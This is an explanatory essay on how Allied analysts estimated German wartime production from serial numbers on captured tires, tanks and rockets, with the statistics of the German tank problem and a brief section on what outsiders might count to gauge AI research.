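# Estimating enemy production from serial numbers, and whether AI systems carry comparable marks

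## Two counting problems: German arms in 1943 and AI research today

During the Second World War, analysts at the American Embassy in London used the numbers on captured equipment and wreckage to estimate how many tires, tanks, trucks and rockets Germany was making. German manufacturers gave each unit of most products its own serial number, usually in order of production. If a factory numbers its tires from 1 upward and somebody finds tire 5,000, the factory has made at least 5,000 tires. With a few dozen tires, an analyst can learn much more than this minimum. Statisticians call the underlying mathematical problem the German tank problem, though the work in London began with tires.

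Governments and independent researchers would now like similar estimates of how much research AI companies do and how fast it is growing. The companies do most of this research out of public view, and they use AI systems for a growing part of it. AI systems may not carry any marks an outsider could count. The German case is a useful starting point because the armaments ministry's own production statistics came to light after the war, so one can check where the counting worked and where it failed.

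### What the Allies wanted to know

Soon after the war, Richard Ruggles, a Harvard economist, and Henry Brodie of the State Department published an account of the London work, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947). They write that Allied planners needed to know the quantities and types of German weapons to set the dates of the invasions and decide what kind of fighting to prepare for. The planners rarely had much evidence. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, when British and American troops had met only one Panther (Germany's Mark V tank), rumors that Germany was building Panthers in large numbers greatly worried Army intelligence.

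Planning the bombing of Germany required more detailed information. At the Casablanca Conference of January 1943, the Allies had adopted a strategic bombing program to attack the industries that supplied the German forces. Before sending bombers to a factory, planners had to ask how essential its product was, who else made it and how much each producer made. They also wanted to know how long the finished product took to reach the army, whether Germany could use a substitute or move the work to other plants, and how quickly a bombed industry recovered.

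In *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, W. W. Rostow, an economist who helped choose targets for the American air forces, writes that he and his colleagues looked for the smallest number of targets whose loss would weaken the German forces most, soonest and for longest. They had to consider quantities at every step. A plant with half of the country's output was a better target than one with a tenth, but bombing either would not do much at the front for some time if Germany had months of finished stock or could divert civilian output.

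Much could depend on a monthly production figure, as with German fighter aircraft. According to Rostow, German output of single-engined fighters rose from 381 in January 1943 to 1,050 in July, and reconnaissance photographs showed the plants expanding. If the growth had continued, the Allies could not have relied on controlling the air over the invasion beaches. The American Eighth Air Force therefore attacked the plants that summer, before it had long-range fighters to escort its bombers. It lost many aircraft. German output had fallen to 560 by December.

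### How conventional intelligence produced its figures

Conventional intelligence estimates of German output drew on prewar statistics, assumptions about industrial capacity, counts of enemy units, and information from agents and prisoners of war. Ruggles and Brodie describe two ways of estimating a national total.

One method took the last good prewar figure for German production and projected it forward. This required estimating how much of its capacity Germany had converted to military work and how intensively it was using its labor and materials. Analysts in London could observe neither directly, so they used British or American experience as a guide to how far a country can expand production in wartime.

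The other route started from the German army. Intelligence officers kept an order of battle, which is a list of the enemy's units, and each type of unit had a standard table of equipment. Multiplying the number of units of each type by their standard equipment gives an estimate of the army's stock. In an invented example, twenty divisions with 150 tanks each would have 3,000 tanks. This assumes that the divisions had the equipment their tables allotted. An estimate of production must also include what the factories made to replace losses and to supply reserves and training schools.

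Evidence about a single plant came from secret sources and interrogated prisoners. The reports contradicted one another, and the analyst had no independent way to tell accurate reports from rumors, so he tended to settle on an output that seemed reasonable. None of these procedures started with a count of what the enemy had actually made, and the totals for tires and tanks were several times too high.

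The Americans had an extra handicap because their own government had never collected the basic facts about foreign industry in one place. According to an essay that the U.S. Naval Institute published after the war, before 1940 you had to ask a country's desk at the State Department how many factories the country had, and the Department of Commerce how many made a particular article.

### The Economic Warfare Division

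The Economic Warfare Division (EWD) of the American Embassy in London ran the serial-number work. Ruggles and Brodie describe the EWD as a centralized intelligence agency in direct contact with its British counterparts. It borrowed analysts from the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence service and a forerunner of the CIA; the Foreign Economic Administration, which handled economic affairs abroad; and the State Department.

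American economic intelligence in London relied heavily on the British from the start. In the CIA's *At Work with Donovan*, an American economist recalls that the predecessor of the OSS sent him to London after less than three weeks of preparation. His orders were to establish close liaison with the Joint Intelligence Committee and the Ministry of Economic Warfare, the British department that studied and attacked the enemy's economy, and to send Washington whatever he could get.

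The American air forces were in a similar position. Their chief planner in Europe, Colonel Richard Hughes, had no staff in 1942 who could evaluate the British material, so he persuaded the ambassador and General Eisenhower to ask for trained civilians. The first three, including Rostow, arrived on 13 September 1942. They became the Enemy Objectives Unit, which was formally part of the EWD, although almost nobody except the ambassador and a few air force officers could enter its offices. Fifteen professionals served in the unit over its 32 months, all but two of them from the OSS.

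The Ministry of Economic Warfare was the most important British partner for the work on serial numbers because its experts on the German rubber industry already had a collection of tire markings. By prior agreement, the British Air Ministry was responsible for all estimates of aircraft production, so the EWD never analyzed aircraft markings, although it did study aircraft tires.

### Why makers mark equipment

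A marking is anything that a maker or inspector stamps, casts or prints on a piece of equipment. German equipment carried many markings, some on the object itself and some on nameplates. Few items had every kind that Ruggles and Brodie list: the maker's name and location, the date of manufacture, the serial number, and various trade marks, casting numbers and mold numbers (which identify the mold used to cast a tire, for example).

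German manufacturers had practical reasons for putting serial numbers on equipment that the enemy might capture. When a part failed in the field, the markings made it possible to trace the part to its factory and batch so that the defect could be corrected. Mechanics also needed the numbers to order the right spare parts, because the German armed forces used many models of the same tank, and a gearbox or radiator that fitted one might not fit another. Parts books therefore listed the ranges of chassis numbers that took each version of a part, and repair depots recorded the chassis and engine numbers of the tanks they worked on.

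Tire makers marked each tire with its date of manufacture in a two-letter code that dealers but not customers could read. Ruggles and Brodie state explicitly that this was a commercial habit unrelated to wartime security. Later security measures were only partial. After 1940, tank assemblers had to replace their names with three-letter codes, but they kept numbering the tanks, presumably because quality control and spare parts still depended on the numbers.

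A manufacturer who numbers products for his own use has a reason to do it consistently, and stopping or scrambling the numbers would cause him problems. An intelligence officer can therefore trust these numbers more than figures meant for publication. He still has to find out what they count, because the manufacturer designed the system for people who already knew.

### When the work began

Ruggles and Brodie date the start of the work to early 1943, the date usually given. By then, they write, the British had gathered markings from about 2,000 tires, some from German aircraft shot down over Britain and some from supply dumps captured in North Africa. The British had used the markings mainly to identify the manufacturers. They had also made some attempts to estimate production from them, but they were short of staff and had more urgent questions, so they agreed to let a few American analysts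 work on the collection. The first report appeared in October 1943.

*The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo 2008) cites a study that complicates the date, "Captured German Tires", written by the Research and Analysis Branch of the OSS and dated 9 December 1942. Somebody in the OSS was evidently writing about captured tires some weeks before the EWD is supposed to have begun. Judging by the title, the study could as easily concern the quality of the rubber as the number of tires produced. It also need not contradict Ruggles and Brodie, who date the EWD's work in London and say that the British had started earlier. The obvious place to look for the order of events would be a May 1945 letter by Sidney Alexander, "Story of the Serial Numbers Analysis", which Guglielmo also cites and which is now in the U.S. National Archives.

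Later retellings have simplified the story. The profile of Ruggles in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Top Influencers* (2021) credits him with figuring out how to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. It leaves out the tires and the British collection, both prominent in the article Ruggles wrote with Brodie.

There are reasons to doubt a popular version of the story set in North Africa in 1941, in which British analysts knew that German factories numbered their tanks consecutively and used captured tanks to work out how many Rommel had brought to Libya. Ruggles and Brodie found that German tank numbers were not consecutive and had gaps that took some effort to measure. Serial numbers are also evidence of how many tanks the factories had made. They would show how many had crossed the Mediterranean only if the shipment happened to carry an unbroken run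 of numbers. The story may have acquired its setting because much of the EWD's later material on tanks came from documents captured in North Africa.

British analysts probably had at least part of the idea before 1943, and the EWD probably turned it into regular production estimates that year.

### What an outsider might count in AI research

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. A training run is one computation that produces or alters these parameters by working through large amounts of data or practice tasks. Developers save the result at intervals, and each fixed, saved version is a snapshot, often labeled with a date. An agent instance is a running copy of a snapshot that carries out a task with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser.

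The wartime terms "design" and "unit" do not apply neatly to AI. A snapshot is more like a tank design than a tank, because a developer can run thousands of agent instances from a single snapshot, limited only by computing hardware. The number of models a company has therefore gives almost no information about how many copies are running.

AI developers now use their own models in the research that leads to the next ones. Agent instances write code, set up experiments and analyze the results, and sometimes the experiments are training runs. Outsiders mostly see the released model, with a name, a price and some documentation. They do not usually see the runs that failed, the models that staff used for months before release, or the models that were never released. The developers themselves provide most of the available figures on how much of the research AI now does.

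The reasons for wanting independent numbers resemble the Allied ones up to a point. A government would like to know how soon much more capable systems will arrive, as the Allies wanted to know how many tanks they would face by a given month. It would also like to know what a developer already has in use, which may be well ahead of what the public can buy. Nobody is choosing bombing targets, but a regulator who has to decide which companies to inspect needs the same sort of detail about who is doing what and at what rate. Several quantities seem worth counting:

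- Training runs, by size as well as by number. Developers make many small runs to test ideas and a few very large ones to build their main models, so a bare total would mostly reflect the small ones. Runs also branch. If engineers return to an earlier snapshot and continue with different settings, whether that makes one run or two is a matter of bookkeeping.
- Unreleased models, and how far the best of them is ahead of the best public one. Many snapshots are only points saved along the way in a single run, and counting them all would exaggerate the number of distinct models.
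- Agent instances at work on research. The number running at one moment is a different quantity from the number started in a month, and since one instance may last a few seconds and another several days, the hours they work may be more informative than either.
- Chips, the specialized processors on which all of this runs. They limit how much training and agent work a developer can do, roughly as the number of molds limits a tire factory. The same chips also serve paying customers, so a count of them gives a ceiling on research and leaves the actual amount open.

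Chips are the only items on this list that a factory makes one by one and ships to a buyer, as German factories did with tires and tanks. The EWD had a sample because the Allies kept capturing German equipment. A training run or an internal agent instance can begin and end on the developer's own computers, so an outsider can count it only if some trace reaches the public or the developer has to report it.

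## Reading the marks on captured tires and tanks

Each tire in the British collection carried a serial number, a two-letter date code and its maker's name in plain letters. When the analysts at the EWD listed each maker's tires by serial number, they could see that the firm had numbered them by some system. To find out how many tires the firm had made in a particular month, they also had to read the date codes.

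### Date codes on tires

Ruggles and Brodie write that the analysts began by assuming that one letter probably stood for the month and the other for the year, and that each month probably had its own fixed letter. Because the tires were at most a few years old, the year letter should take three to six different values and the month letter twelve, so the position with more variety was the month.

When a firm had many tires in the sample and one continuous series of serial numbers, the analysts took all the tires with the same year letter, sorted them by serial number and read off the month letters in order. For other firms, the sample was too small and left gaps in the sequence, so the analysts looked for words that fit the month letters they had.

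| Maker | Month letters, January to December | Where the letters come from |
|---|---|---|
| Dunlop | T I E B R A P O L N U D | "Dunlop Arbeit" ("Dunlop work") spelled backward |
| Fulda | F U L D A M U N S T E R | name of the firm and a city |
| Phoenix | F O N I X H A M B U R G | name of the firm and a city |
| Semperit | A B C D E F G H I J K L | the alphabet |

Once an analyst knows a few letters and their positions, they can guess a phrase like "Fonix Hamburg" and use it to fill in the missing months. In the Fulda code, as Ruggles and Brodie print it, the letter U stands for both February and July. Either the firm put up with the ambiguity or the printed code contains a mistake. The serial number would usually settle which of the two months a tire came from, since five months of production separate them.

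The analysts needed outside evidence to match the year letters to years. They knew that some tire sizes, especially for aircraft, were new, so the year letters on those tires had to be recent. Other tires seemed to be the original equipment of vehicles or aircraft that were themselves dated. At some companies 1939 stood out because output dropped sharply when the plants converted to military tires. Once the analysts had reliable dates for one manufacturer, they could often work out another's year letters by comparing how the two companies' tires in the sample were spread over time.

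### The Continental puzzle

Continental, the largest tire company, was harder to decode. Its month letters were the twelve letters of Braunschweig, the city where, according to Ruggles and Brodie, it had its central offices. (The collectors' list *German Ordnance Codes* (2026) places a Continental company in Hannover, but the solution does not depend on the address.) When the analysts put the tires in order of serial number, the letters did not spell Braunschweig forward or backward.

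Either Continental had used an anagram, or the letters ran in the normal order of the word and the serial numbers were out of order. The analysts doubted the anagram, because Continental's dealers would have needed a code book to read a date that the firm only wanted to hide from customers. In the second case, Continental would have given each month its own band of serial numbers and scattered the bands, so that February's tires might have higher numbers than June's.

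The two readings date the output differently, and they also differ on whether any numbers go unused. A firm that sets aside a band of numbers for each month has to guess how many it will need and will usually have some left over, while a continuous series leaves none.

Once the analysts had enough tires, they could test whether Continental had set aside a band of numbers for each month. Suppose a firm makes 20,000 tires a month and the sample contains twenty from each month. Neighboring tires from the same month will be about 1,000 numbers apart. If the firm had set aside 30,000 numbers for each month, the jump from the last sampled tire of one month to the first of the next would average about 11,000, and it would vary with the month's output. The analysts used the standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary, to compare the gaps between Continental's monthly groups with the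 gaps within them. The gaps between months varied no more than the others, so the analysts concluded that Continental had numbered its tires in one continuous series and that the anagram was the real code.

### From dates to monthly output

Once the months are in order, a month's output is roughly the difference between its first and last serial numbers. If a firm's last May tire in the sample is number 41,000 and its first June tire is number 42,000, June's numbers began somewhere between the two. The analyst estimates the start of July in the same way, and the difference between the two starting points is June's approximate output. Only the latest month, which has no later tires to show where it ended, needs a formula to estimate how far the serial numbers continue past the highest one found.

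Five manufacturers made over 70 percent of German tires and accounted for about 1,400 of the 2,000 cases. The EWD used these to estimate each firm's monthly output for all but a few months from 1939 to mid-1943. Spread evenly, 1,400 tires would be about five per firm per month. If five tires came from a month's output of 20,000, their serial numbers would be about 4,000 apart, so an analyst could easily misplace the start of the month by a thousand or two. This error moves output from one month into the next, so it affects yearly totals much less.

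Two more firms, with 10 percent of output between them, had enough tires in the sample to estimate their output for scattered months in 1941 and 1942. For the four firms that made the remaining 20 percent, the EWD had to estimate output more crudely, in round figures, from their share of the tires in the sample. This method makes sense only if the sample contains each firm's tires in proportion to its output.

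At first, the mix of tires in the collection did not match the mix being produced. Almost 60 percent of the collected tires were aircraft tires, because so many had been taken from planes shot down over Britain. The serial numbers showed that aircraft tires were only 15 percent of output. An aircraft tire was therefore more than eight times as likely as a truck tire to end up in the collection: (60/15) ÷ (40/85) = 8.5.

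Only three German firms made aircraft tires, and a sample that mixed aircraft and truck tires would make those firms look much larger than they were. Suppose two firms each make 10,000 tires a month. The first makes only truck tires, and the second makes half truck tires and half aircraft tires. If an aircraft tire is 8.5 times as likely to be sampled as a truck tire, the second firm will have nearly five times as many tires in the sample as the first.

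The EWD dealt with this by separating the aircraft tires from the truck tires and treating them as two samples. After that, the share of each large firm in the sample agreed with its share of output as calculated from serial numbers. This was good evidence for using the same shortcut on the small firms, although it was still an extrapolation from large producers to small ones. Ruggles and Brodie add some reasons for thinking that no group of plants was badly over-represented:

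- Every known German tire plant appeared in the sample.
- Most output was in a few standard sizes, and apart from aircraft tires the factories did not specialize.
- Many of the German units in Africa had come from Russia and brought their equipment with them, so the tires captured there were not just the output of whichever plants supplied Africa.

The monthly figures also looked plausible. They fell sharply during the conversion to military production and then rose to a level well below the peacetime peak, as expected when factories switch to larger, harder-to-make tires. For months with many tires in the sample, the analysts recalculated the output from a random fraction of the cases and got much the same answer. Allied bombers hit one of the plants while the analysts were preparing the first report, so they could check the damage by comparing the plant's monthly figures before and after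 the raid.

Ruggles and Brodie put the first sample at about 0.3 percent of the tires it was meant to represent. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate that Germany made about 175,000 tires a month in early 1943. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 tires would be 0.3 percent of less than four months' production, and it must have been a far smaller share of all the tires made since 1939.

After the report of October 1943, the EWD began collecting tire markings systematically. By July 1944 it had more than 11,000 cases, enough to estimate monthly output from serial numbers for 98 percent of the industry. It then stopped making general studies and only updated the figures for individual manufacturers. By then it was also using the tires to measure pipeline time, the delay between the date on a tire and its appearance with the army. Some markings included the percentage of natural rubber,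 which helped the analysts work out how quickly Germany was using up its stocks.

### Where the tank numbers came from

Tanks were the next subject. For its first tank report the EWD had about 1,200 chassis numbers, and the majority came from captured documents.

The tanks' log books were the most informative records. Each gave a tank's chassis number, engine number, date of manufacture and the name or code of the firm that had assembled it, so a single book could connect four facts that an inspector might never find together on a burnt-out hull. Papers captured at divisional headquarters sometimes listed a unit's tanks by type and chassis number, and repair depots kept records of every tank they had worked on. Spare parts books gave ranges of chassis numbers, which showed analysts how the numbering was organized but not how many tanks had been built.

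Soldiers in the field supplied fewer numbers. According to an Allied headquarters report of March 1943, excerpted in Lone Sentry's *Captured Material in North Africa*, fighting units lacked the technical knowledge to decide which captured equipment to send back and were usually too busy to arrange it. In Tunisia the Allies handed most of the captured equipment straight to the French. Technical intelligence staff did record some markings in North Africa, and the EWD could have a few tanks examined closely in Britain and the United States.

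Many of the tanks on a list from a headquarters or a repair depot may have had neighboring numbers if their unit received them in one delivery. Fifty such tanks would be less useful for estimating total production than fifty found in fifty different places, a weakness that Ruggles and Brodie do not discuss.

### Number bands and blocks of 100

Each tire maker had kept its own series, but each type of tank had a single series, whoever made it. Mark I tanks had numbers from 0 to 20,000, Mark IIs from 20,000 to 30,000, and so on. When the EWD sorted the known numbers for a type, it found that each producer's numbers fell in one or more bands, and concluded that some central authority had allotted them.

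The producers did not always use up their bands. The analysts also noticed that two models of the same type never shared a block of 100 numbers, which kept the ranges in the parts books to round numbers. When a producer changed models in the middle of a block, the rest of the block stayed empty. German designs changed constantly, so there were many such gaps, and an analyst who treated the series as continuous would have counted many tanks that were never built.

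The later Panther shows how large the error could be. *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)*, a hobbyist's compilation (the abbreviation is German for chassis number), gives these figures for the Panther's first model, the D:

| Maker | First chassis number | Last chassis number | Tanks built |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAN | 210001 | 210254 | 242 |
| Daimler-Benz | 211001 | 211250 | 250 |
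| Henschel | 212001 | 212130 | 130 |
| MNH | 213001 | 213220 | 220 |

The numbers run from 210001 to 213220, a span of 3,220, but the four firms built only 842 tanks. Anyone who assumed the numbers had no gaps would have overestimated production almost fourfold.

The same compilation is largely consistent with the rule about blocks. It lists eleven cases of a maker starting on one of the three main Panther models, and in ten of them the first tank has the first number in a block of 100. The exception is MAN's second model, the A, which seems to start at 210255, immediately after the firm's last D.

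In 1943 the analysts had no such lists and had to estimate the size of the holes from the sample itself. If producers filled each block from the bottom and often stopped before the top, low endings such as 07 or 18 should be more common than high ones such as 85. The EWD sorted its chassis numbers by their last two digits and got this result:

| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
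|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

If every block had been full, each quarter would hold about 25 percent of the cases, but for the Mark II the lowest quarter holds four times as many cases as the highest.

Ruggles and Brodie say that it was "relatively simple" to go from this table to the number of tanks, but they print no formula. One could do it as follows. The lowest quarters of the Mark II blocks, with 25 numbers each, account for 42 percent of the cases. If the producers used all of these numbers and every tank was equally likely to turn up in the sample, an average block contained 25 ÷ 0.42, or about 60 tanks. The producers therefore used about 60 percent of the 100 numbers in an average block.

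The quarters can be worked out separately in the same way. The second has 33 percent of the cases, so it held about 25 × 33/42, or 20 tanks. The third held about 9 and the last about 6, so the four quarters again total about 60. If the known Mark II numbers occupied a hypothetical twenty blocks, the analyst would estimate about 1,200 tanks, compared with 2,000 from the numbers alone.

For the Mark I, this method gives blocks about 68 percent full, and for the Mark III, about 83 percent. For the Mark IV, the first three quarters have nearly equal counts and only the last has a low count, which suggests that most blocks were filled to at least 75. Averaging the first three quarters gives about 84 percent.

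Some models must have ended after five or ten tanks of a new block, which would have left part of the lowest quarter empty. The 60 percent estimate rests on the assumption that this quarter was full, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. It is also subject to sampling error. Ruggles and Brodie do not state how many of their 1,200 numbers came from Mark IIs. If 300 did, the figure of 42 percent could easily be off by three points in either direction, which would put the used share of a block anywhere from about 56 to 64 percent.

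In the table, a higher quarter sometimes equaled a lower one but never significantly exceeded it. Ruggles and Brodie found this somewhat reassuring, because it is the pattern expected when blocks fill from the bottom and the sample has no strong biases. They also had an independent check, an estimate of engine production from the engines' own serial numbers. Gearboxes, which the EWD examined after the first tank report, were even simpler to analyze because their series had no gaps.

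### Breaking the makers' codes

The first tank report also gave the number of assemblers and their relative importance. To do this, the EWD had to work out which assembler each three-letter code stood for, since these codes replaced the assemblers' names after 1940.

Michael Heidler, who has compiled a book of the codes, wrote in *Small Arms Review* in 2012 that German arms makers had used code markings to conceal their identities since the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles allowed only approved firms to produce weapons. The army first used numbers. When it reached 999, in April 1940, it switched to groups of up to three lower-case letters, assigned mostly at random. It printed very few copies of the code lists, and even the plants that assembled the weapons did not know which firms the codes on their parts represented. In 1944 Mauser, the rifle maker, sent its suppliers a questionnaire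 to find out who they were, and some did not reply.

Random letters contain no pattern to solve. The EWD could identify the tank assemblers anyway, because the order had changed one marking on the tank and left the others alone. According to Ruggles and Brodie, the analysts had several ways to match a tank with a code to an earlier tank with a name:

- Each assembler had its own kind of nameplate. Some used copper and others plastic, steel or zinc, and the lettering differed from firm to firm. Most went on using the same design when they replaced the name with a code. Krupp's plant at Magdeburg just filed its name off the old plates and stamped "bqo" on them.
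- Some firms did change their plates but went on numbering tanks in bands that the EWD had already linked to them.
- An army inspector had to test every tank before the army accepted it, and he stamped it with his personal number. One or more inspectors worked at each assembly plant, and their numbers stayed the same when the codes came in.
- In a few log books somebody had written the assembler's name where the code should have been. Even when the log book was no longer with its tank, the chassis number in it showed which band the firm used, and other tanks in that band carried the code.

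The collectors' lists bear out the Krupp identification. *German Ordnance Codes* has bqo as Friedrich Krupp Grusonwerk in Magdeburg-Buckau.

Manufacturers did not all switch from names to codes at the same time. The NSU Kettenkrad Homepage, a site about a small half-tracked motorcycle, shows a data plate from 1942 with the maker's name written out in full. Firms that switched late were useful to analysts, who could already attribute more of their recent markings to them when the codes appeared.

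### Inspector 109

The EWD's longest chain of identifications began with a V-2, the German long-range rocket. Well before Germany started firing V-2s at England, one fell in Sweden, and the Allies flew the pieces to Britain. EWD staff found over 200 sets of markings on the pieces, but hardly any named a manufacturer. A very small stamp on the venturi, the opening for the rocket's jet, showed that inspector 109 had passed the part.

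The EWD kept its records in two files, one arranged by inspectors' numbers and the other by manufacturers. Ruggles and Brodie describe how the analysts went back and forth between them. The inspectors' file showed stamp 109 on certain heavy shells, which also carried the maker's code "aux". The manufacturers' file showed that "aux" had made many kinds of ammunition, and that several other inspectors had stamped it.

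They looked up these other inspectors in the first file. Before the letter codes, several of them had stamped ammunition with the symbol "P*". The manufacturers' file had a group of items marked "P*", some from as early as 1938, when only Polte in Magdeburg made certain special types of ammunition, including a new 2-centimeter anti-aircraft shell. The EWD concluded that Polte had produced the venturi, and confirmed this after the war.

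*German Ordnance Codes* also lists aux as the code for Polte's Magdeburg works. But the analysts were right not to rely on the letter P alone. Heidler writes that under the secret system of the 1920s, P stood for Polte, but P followed by a number stood for a different firm that was making ammunition illegally. A cartridge case marked P131, for example, came from a factory in Berlin. The type of shell was stronger evidence because only one company had been making it.

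Each step in this chain is uncertain, because an inspector could have moved to another plant or covered two at once. The conclusion was stronger than its weakest step because several inspectors connected "aux" to "P*", and it would be odd if they had all moved together from one company to another.

Ruggles and Brodie's account shows that the Allies tried to decode the letters and largely succeeded, at least for tanks. Some writers on German markings believe otherwise. Heidler says there is no proof that Allied teams even tried. Gerhard Wirnsberger, in an older introduction reproduced on the collectors' page *German WWII Ordnance Codes*, says Allied intelligence made concerted efforts and failed. Wirnsberger has a point if he means the whole system. Heidler's book lists 9,300 codes, and the EWD needed only the few that appeared on equipment it cared about. Even among those, it never identified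 some of the gun makers or the plant that assembled the V-2.

### Forms and manuals for the field teams

The trail to Polte depended on someone recording an inspector's stamp on a heavy shell before anyone knew it would matter. Early on, recording a useful mark was largely luck. Collectors copied markings more or less indiscriminately, missing valuable ones and wasting a lot of time on useless ones.

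According to Lone Sentry, American ordnance intelligence teams inspected captured guns, had them tested for anything new and shipped the interesting ones to the research center at Aberdeen, Maryland. A gun with no new features might go to a training area instead. The EWD, by contrast, could learn as much from the hundredth tank of a familiar model as from the first, provided somebody wrote down its numbers.

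After studying the equipment and its markings, the EWD drew up a form for each type of equipment, with spaces for the forty to fifty most important groups of markings. Each form came with a manual containing examples and photographs of every marking, so that teams in different places would record the same things in the same way. In London, the staff filed the cards for easy comparison and plotted new markings on charts as they arrived. A number above the previous highest extended the estimate at once, and the staff could immediately see when a tank's number and date did not fit the series.

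The EWD used the same approach for trucks and half-tracks, which almost 50 firms made in over 70 models. Its April 1944 report on these vehicles drew on about 4,000 cases, three-quarters of them from captured documents. When V-1 flying bombs began falling on London that summer, there were no log books to capture, and the teams had to work from wreckage. The EWD gave them a special form and manual for more than 100 markings on parts they might still be able to identify.

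## The formula that turns serial numbers into a total

To estimate a tire maker's output in the latest month, the analysts in London had to add something to the highest serial number in their collection. Working out how much to add is called the German tank problem.

### The highest number plus an average gap

The textbook problem is simpler than any the EWD faced. A factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N without gaps. The enemy captures k of them at random, so that every set of k tanks is equally likely. The highest captured number, or sample maximum, is m. The problem is to estimate N from k and m.

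Suppose four captured tanks have the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. The factory has made at least 60 tanks. The missing numbers below 60 fall into four gaps: 18 below 19, 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That is 56 missing numbers, or an average of 14 per gap. Any tanks numbered above 60 form one more gap, and in a random sample there is no reason to expect it to be longer or shorter than the others. The estimate is therefore 60 + 14 = 74.

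In general, m − k numbers are missing below the maximum, and they lie in k gaps. The average gap is (m − k)/k, which equals m/k − 1, so:

estimate of N = m + m/k − 1

With a single tank the estimate is 2m − 1, which puts that tank in the middle of the series. If the sample includes every tank, m and k both equal N, and so does the estimate.

### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. It is unbiased if the average of its guesses equals the true value. In *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) work out the average by counting samples.

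Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from N. All C(N, k) samples are equally likely. For the highest number to be m, the sample must contain m itself and k − 1 of the m − 1 numbers below it. The probability is therefore

P(highest number is m) = C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

To get the average highest number, multiply each possible m by its probability and add up the results from m = k to m = N. Two facts about C simplify the sum. The product m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k), and the sum of C(m, k) from m = k to N equals C(N + 1, k + 1). The average is then

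k × C(N + 1, k + 1) / C(N, k) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1)

Solving this for N gives N = (average highest number) × (k + 1)/k − 1. An analyst has only one observed maximum, m, and uses it in place of the average. This gives the estimate m(k + 1)/k − 1, which equals m + m/k − 1.

Suppose there are six tanks, numbered 1 to 6, and the enemy captures two. The highest serial number is 6 in five of the 15 possible pairs, 5 in four, 4 in three, 3 in two and 2 in one. The estimates are 8, 6.5, 5, 3.5 and 2, respectively. They average 6 over the 15 pairs, although no single pair gives that answer. An unbiased formula is right on average over many samples, but any one estimate may not be close.

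Another unbiased rule uses all the captured numbers instead of only the highest. It doubles their average and subtracts 1, which gives 79.5 for the four tanks. But it can give a total lower than the highest captured number. If the numbers had been 1, 2, 3 and 60, it would have given 32.

The other numbers add no information about the total because, once the highest number is known to be 60, the remaining three are equally likely to be any three of the 59 below it. This is true whether the factory made 60 tanks or 6,000. In *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, Lee and Miller (2022) tried using the second-highest number, which gives 69 in the example, as well as lower-ranking numbers and weighted mixtures. None had a smaller variance, the usual measure of how widely estimates scatter, than the original formula. Statistical theory shows that, in the ideal case, no unbiased estimator of N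 does.

### How quickly the uncertainty shrinks

The variance of the estimate is

(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2))

The estimate's standard deviation is close to N/(k + 1) when N is much larger than k. If the factory in the example really made 74 tanks, estimates from samples of four would have a standard deviation of about 15.

Doubling the sample roughly halves the standard deviation of the formula's estimate, whereas an ordinary average needs about four times as many observations for the same reduction. The rule that doubles the average serial number is as accurate as the formula when one tank has been captured, but with 20 tanks its variance is more than seven times as large. The percentage error hardly depends on the total. Twenty randomly captured tanks give a standard deviation of about 5 percent of the total whether the factory has made 1,000 tanks or 100,000.

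An interval shows how large N could plausibly be. If N is large, the chance that all k captured numbers fall within the lowest fraction p of the series is about p multiplied by itself k times. With four tanks and a true total 2.1 times the highest number seen, that chance is (1/2.1)⁴, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from m to about 2.1m. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, which holds for large totals:

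| Tanks captured (k) | Estimate of N | Standard deviation, as a share of N | 95% interval for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2m | 58% | m to 20m |
| 2 | 1.5m | 35% | m to 4.5m |
| 3 | 1.33m | 26% | m to 2.7m |
| 4 | 1.25m | 20% | m to 2.1m |
| 5 | 1.2m | 17% | m to 1.8m |
| 10 | 1.1m | 9% | m to 1.35m |
| 20 | 1.05m | 5% | m to 1.16m |

An estimate from one tank is very imprecise, since the upper limit is twenty times the tank's serial number. With ten tanks, the interval is usually narrow enough to distinguish a few hundred tanks from a few thousand.

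*Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population* (Höhle and Held, 2006) gives an exact version for small totals, taken from the statistician Leo Goodman. For the tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, this version gives an interval from 60 to 125.

An analyst can also run the calculation backward to decide how large a sample to collect. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) does this for a small drone that follows a smell to its source. The drone has to estimate whether its strongest reading so far is close to the true peak, which is the same problem with concentrations in place of serial numbers. It needs at least 17 readings for 97.5 percent confidence that the true peak is no more than 25 percent above the strongest reading. Tightening the margin to 10 percent raises the minimum to 39, and the same minimums apply to tanks.

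### When the first number is unknown

A factory may start its series at 5,001 or some other number that an outsider does not know. The analyst then has to estimate both ends, using the spread between the lowest and highest numbers in the sample:

estimate of N = (highest − lowest) × (k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

For the four tanks, the spread is 60 − 19 = 41, so the estimate is 41 × 5/3 − 1, or about 67. The reasoning about gaps gives the same result. There are 42 numbers from 19 to 60, and the 38 missing from the sample form three gaps that average 12.7 numbers. Adding one average gap at each end gives 42 + 25.3 = 67.3.

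The estimate is less accurate when the first number is unknown. Its variance is 2k/(k − 1) times as large as before, which is always more than double.

Clark and colleagues derived this formula in 2021 and wrote that they had not found it in print, but Goodman had published it in 1952 in "Serial Number Analysis". A 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir describes Goodman as following up the work of Ruggles and Brodie, although popular accounts often credit the wartime analysts with the whole theory. According to the memoir, he introduced the minimum-variance unbiased estimators, for both known and unknown first numbers, and a way to estimate their variance.

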